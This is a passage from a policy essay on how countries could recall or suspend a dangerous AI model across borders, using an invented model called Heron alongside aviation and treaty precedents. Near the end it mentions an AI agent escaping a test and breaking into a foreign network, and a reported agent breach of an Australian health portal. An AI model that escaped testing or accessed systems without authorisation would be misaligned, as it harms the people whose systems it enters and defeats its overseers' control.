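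A developer could instead offer a model over an API for six months before publishing the weights. Outsiders would have time to find better scaffolds and new jailbreaks while the developer could still withdraw the model, and the developer could fully re-test it before deciding whether to publish. Researchers who need the weights would have to wait, and by the time businesses got them, the model would be behind the frontier. The delay would achieve less if a rival published a similar model in the meantime.

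## How could a recall work across borders?

Suppose a hundred countries have accepted one international approval of Heron, the invented model. Its developer, Calder, has its offices and servers in one of them, the host state. Researchers in another country then discover that Heron can break into hospital networks. Their government can block Heron at home, but criminals abroad can still use it to attack that country's hospitals over the internet. Only Calder and the host state can switch it off for everyone.

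A national block on a model protects against accidents, such as wrong medical advice to local patients, much as banning a foreign aircraft from a country's airspace keeps the danger out. But it does very little to prevent people abroad from using the model to attack the country. Anyone drafting an international agreement on recalls would first have to settle who decides whether to recall a model.

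### Who gives the order

One option is for an international body to order the recall. A government reports the danger to the body, whose technical staff repeat the tests, and a council of member states votes on whether to issue the order. Every member must already have a law that makes the body's orders binding on companies in its territory. The host state then closes the main service, and other members stop any cloud companies that hold copies of the weights from running the model. One decision covers every member, but governments would have to let foreign governments vote on recalls that affect some of their most valuable companies.

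Under a host-state order, the country where the developer operates decides whether to stop the model, then tells the other members what it has done, why, and what would allow the model to return. This can be done within hours, as in June 2026, but foreign governments have no say in whether the model stops or returns.

Under local suspension, any member can immediately stop the model on its own territory without asking permission. That member sends its evidence to the international body, which repeats the tests and recommends either that the other members follow or that the first member lift its suspension. Users in other countries keep their access until their own governments decide whether to follow.

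### How aviation divides the work

Aviation comes closest to local suspension. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets aircraft safety standards in Annex 8 to its founding treaty. The annex requires the state of design, which has authority over the company that designed the aircraft, to send safety information, often as an airworthiness directive, to the countries where the aircraft are registered. According to ICAO's *Circular 95*, each of these countries then decides whether its aircraft are still fit to fly. ICAO can't ground an aircraft type. In March 2019, many countries grounded the 737 MAX before its state of design did.

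States of registry must also have a system for reporting faults in large aircraft back to the organisation responsible for the design, as *Chapter 3 Volume 2*, a set of online notes on the annex, explains.

Brazil described a gap in these duties in a working paper for ICAO's assembly, *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022). The state of design has to pass on only mandatory safety information, but airlines and foreign regulators also rely on manuals and service bulletins, which manufacturers supply on commercial terms. An AI agreement should therefore list what the host state must send, such as the affected versions, the test results and the measures that reduce the danger, so that foreign authorities don't depend on what Calder chooses to tell them.

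A report on a jailbreak is riskier to share than a report on a mechanical defect, because it may contain the prompts an attacker needs. The host state could tell every member which model is affected and how to protect against the jailbreak, but give the prompts only to the testers who have to reproduce it.

Sometimes one country is responsible for an aircraft's design and another for its manufacture. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, notes that the agreement between the two countries must cover what happens if the country responsible for the design suspends or revokes the aircraft's type certificate. International agreements on AI models need a similar clause, because a developer in one country may rent data centres in another. Without it, the country with the data centres might have no duty to act.

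### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or individual projects, that comply with international standards for overseeing AI. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major powers could start the organisation, and that their trade rules would give other countries a reason to join.

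An organisation that certifies governments wouldn't have to test every model or give orders to companies, so it could be fairly small. It could certify only governments that have a working power to suspend models. Few countries have such a power today, so this requirement alone would change a lot. The organisation could test the power with unannounced drills, in which a government has 24 hours to get a harmless test model switched off. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index published in November, already assesses countries on related abilities, such as joint investigations and enforcement against foreign AI providers.

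If the host state is certified but leaves Heron running, it can lose its certificate for failing to enforce its rules, and other members would then restrict trade with it. The threat might change the government's mind, but carrying it out would do little about Heron in the short term, because Calder already has its chips. An import ban would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with Heron, and customs officers can't tell by looking at a car part whether an AI model helped design it. If the host state were the United States, members would risk their trade with the world's largest economy over a single model.

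Trager and colleagues borrow partly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which monitors countries' rules against money laundering. Countries on its "grey list" have committed to fix weaknesses within agreed timeframes, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). TaxGuru reports that the FATF updates its lists at three meetings a year, and that listing a country doesn't prevent legitimate trade with it. If the meetings are evenly spaced, the average wait between a new problem and the next meeting is two months. That may be fast enough for dealing with a country's weak laws, but it is too slow for recalling a model that is attacking hospitals.

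A sanction aimed at the model would work faster. Members could agree in advance that if a host state ignores a confirmed danger for 48 hours, they will all block the model, stop their cloud companies from running it and ban their businesses from paying for it. If Calder earned half its revenue in those countries, it might switch Heron off everywhere without an order from its own government. The organisation could then save decertification for governments that refuse repeatedly.

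Military use would probably fall outside such an agreement. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes similar exemptions for defence and national security across the countries it covers. A recall could therefore end public access to Heron while the host state's armed forces kept using it.

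### Suspension powers in draft agreements

International oversight can be much more intrusive than certification. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a range from countries reporting on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of large data centres, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is an intrusive draft treaty. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A technical body would monitor large training runs and could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. In an emergency, the body's head could change some of the treaty's limits immediately, but the changes would lapse after 30 days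 unless an executive council approved them.

The council would initially consist of the United States and China. It could make new decisions only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, these rules would let either country cancel a pause on a training run by one of its own companies.

The treaty's power to pause training doesn't extend to recalling finished models. Its drafters acknowledge that their framework focuses on preventing training and that controlling running models would require more invasive measures. Under the treaty, data centres could keep running older models if they were monitored. The drafters also accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, though they would ban large modifications to them. A recall agreement could still use the treaty's emergency procedure, in which a technical official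 acts first and governments then have a fixed time to confirm the decision.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes closer to a recall clause. It proposes digital certificates for high-risk AI systems, which an authority could suspend or revoke on any of four grounds:

- a serious incident occurs;
- the evidence behind the certificate turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete;
- the system changes beyond its approved scope;
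- regulators change their thresholds.

Revocations would go into a tamper-evident log that regulators, insurers and operators could all check. A hospital's software in any country could check the log and switch to a fallback on the day Heron lost its certificate. Criminals would ignore the certificate, so somebody would still have to shut down the service.

Governments also need rules for leaving an agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that they mostly dealt with how one country could leave, and that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

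Without a notice period, a host state might leave a recall agreement as soon as an order affected its own company. If it had to give four months' notice, a two-week suspension would end before it could leave. The state could still break the agreement openly. Finke assumes that countries can't physically halt each other's AI development, and in that case the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to their reputation.

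### What allies lost in June

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June cut off allied users along with everyone else. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that Anthropic told developers existing Fable 5 sessions would end with an error and new API requests would fail. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the issue of technological sovereignty. British users got no exemption, even though Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5 before release.

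Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pairs his remark with a memorandum that the US administration issued a week before the order. The memorandum told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system their staff relied on unless the government knew and approved. The United States then had Anthropic cut off US allies' access to an AI system, the kind of disruption the memorandum was meant to prevent at home.

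An abrupt shutdown may push some foreign users towards models that nobody can switch off. Sridhar Vembu, the former head of the Indian software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller models, including Indian and Chinese open-source ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic disables Mythos, Fable models over US govt's foreign access ban*. Later recalls could then be less effective, because fewer people would be using models that can be recalled.

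A host state could reduce these losses by warning allied authorities before the shutdown, giving them evidence they could check, and keeping access open for named foreign defenders. After the June order, foreign defenders waited longer than American ones to regain access to Mythos 5.

### When the host state protects its own company

A host state can also act too slowly. Suppose there is a 32% chance that Heron is causing $200 million of harm a day, and that the only remedy is a suspension costing $20 million a day. The expected harm is $64 million a day, so the world would gain from the suspension. But if 20% of the harm and 75% of the cost fall on the host state, its expected harm is about $13 million a day and its cost is $15 million, so a government that considered only its own citizens would leave Heron running.

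The host state may also want the company's models for its own defence, or worry about its reputation as a supplier. Rozenshtein notes that the US government had a reason to settle the June dispute quickly, because a long ban could reduce confidence in the American AI industry.

Foreign governments therefore need a way to act without the host state. They could misuse it, since a country with its own AI industry might exaggerate a danger to drive out a competitor. Quick tests by an international body would help expose such exaggeration, especially if the body also tested the complaining country's own models.

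### One emergency, from report to expiry

Suppose 40 countries have an agreement that combines the three options. Any member can suspend a model at home, the host state has 24 hours to respond, and the international body can issue a provisional order if the response is inadequate.

On Monday morning, attackers lock a hospital's records in a country far from the host state. By noon, investigators have traced the attack to Heron. The country's authority blocks Heron at home and sends the same report to the host state, the international body and Calder. Any member government, approved tester or developer may file a report, so the host state can't hide a danger by staying silent.

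Part of the evidence is secret because an intelligence agency intercepted the attackers' messages and doesn't want to reveal how. The body's testers can often avoid this problem by repeating the attack, which takes only the prompts and access to Heron. If the messages are essential, three experts with security clearance, one of them from the host state, could read them and report only whether the messages support the claim.

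Calder has secrets too, including Heron's weights and the design of its filters. The 2025 draft treaty would let inspectors examine training data and code under supervision, with a record of their access, but not take them away. The same rule could apply here. The body must also request Calder's logs quickly. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days. If Calder had a similar limit, its logs could be deleted during a five-week argument over access unless somebody had ordered the company to preserve them.

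By Tuesday noon, two teams have confirmed the attack, but the host state says it needs more time. The head of the body orders a 14-day suspension without waiting for a vote. If the agreement had required unanimous consent from a 15-member council, and each member had an independent 90% chance of supporting a justified order, all 15 would agree only 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). A simple majority would almost certainly support it. Real votes aren't independent, because allies tend to vote together and the host state has a company to protect.

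Waiting for a vote would also be expensive. If there is an 81% chance that the danger is real, and a real danger would cause $200 million of harm a day, each day of delay costs $162 million in expected harm, compared with $20 million for a day of suspension.

Powerful countries may refuse to join without a veto. One compromise is to let them veto an extension of an order but not its first 14 days. During that time, the host state could get Heron repaired or present its own evidence. The order would then expire unless a majority voted to extend it and no country vetoed the extension. If the host state did veto it, other members could keep their national blocks in place.

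The body has no police, so it relies on the host state to enforce the order. If the host state refuses, the other members can apply the agreed sanctions against Heron. If it complies, the body still has to check that Heron has been withdrawn. Testers in several countries can send requests at random times and compare any answers with the fingerprint the body took when it approved Heron.

Hidden copies are harder to find. The 2025 draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility. This limit makes a large secret training run impractically slow, but running a finished model takes far less computing. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a model with two trillion parameters at half a byte per parameter. Someone with a copy of Heron could therefore serve a small group of users from chips that no inspector has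 to visit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that imperfect verification methods can still work well in combination. It also warns that they require substantial political will, and that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to something much more modest. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate "communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The channel is meant to help de-escalate serious incidents. But InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no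 starting date and didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would share.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the planned US-China alert channel would let either country promptly warn the other. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November.

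The AI incident channel that the US and China are planning could be valuable if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network. A quick message that the attack was an accident might prevent retaliation, and details of the agent's behaviour could help Chinese engineers stop it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo names unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

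Nothing announced so far would let either country order the other to suspend a model. Washington could ask Beijing to stop a Chinese service, but Beijing could refuse. Neither side is likely to send full details of a jailbreak, because the other could use them for its own attacks. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow.

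A bilateral channel also leaves out other countries that an incident might affect. According to VOA, Australia says an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. A warning sent from Washington to Beijing would not have reached the people running that portal.
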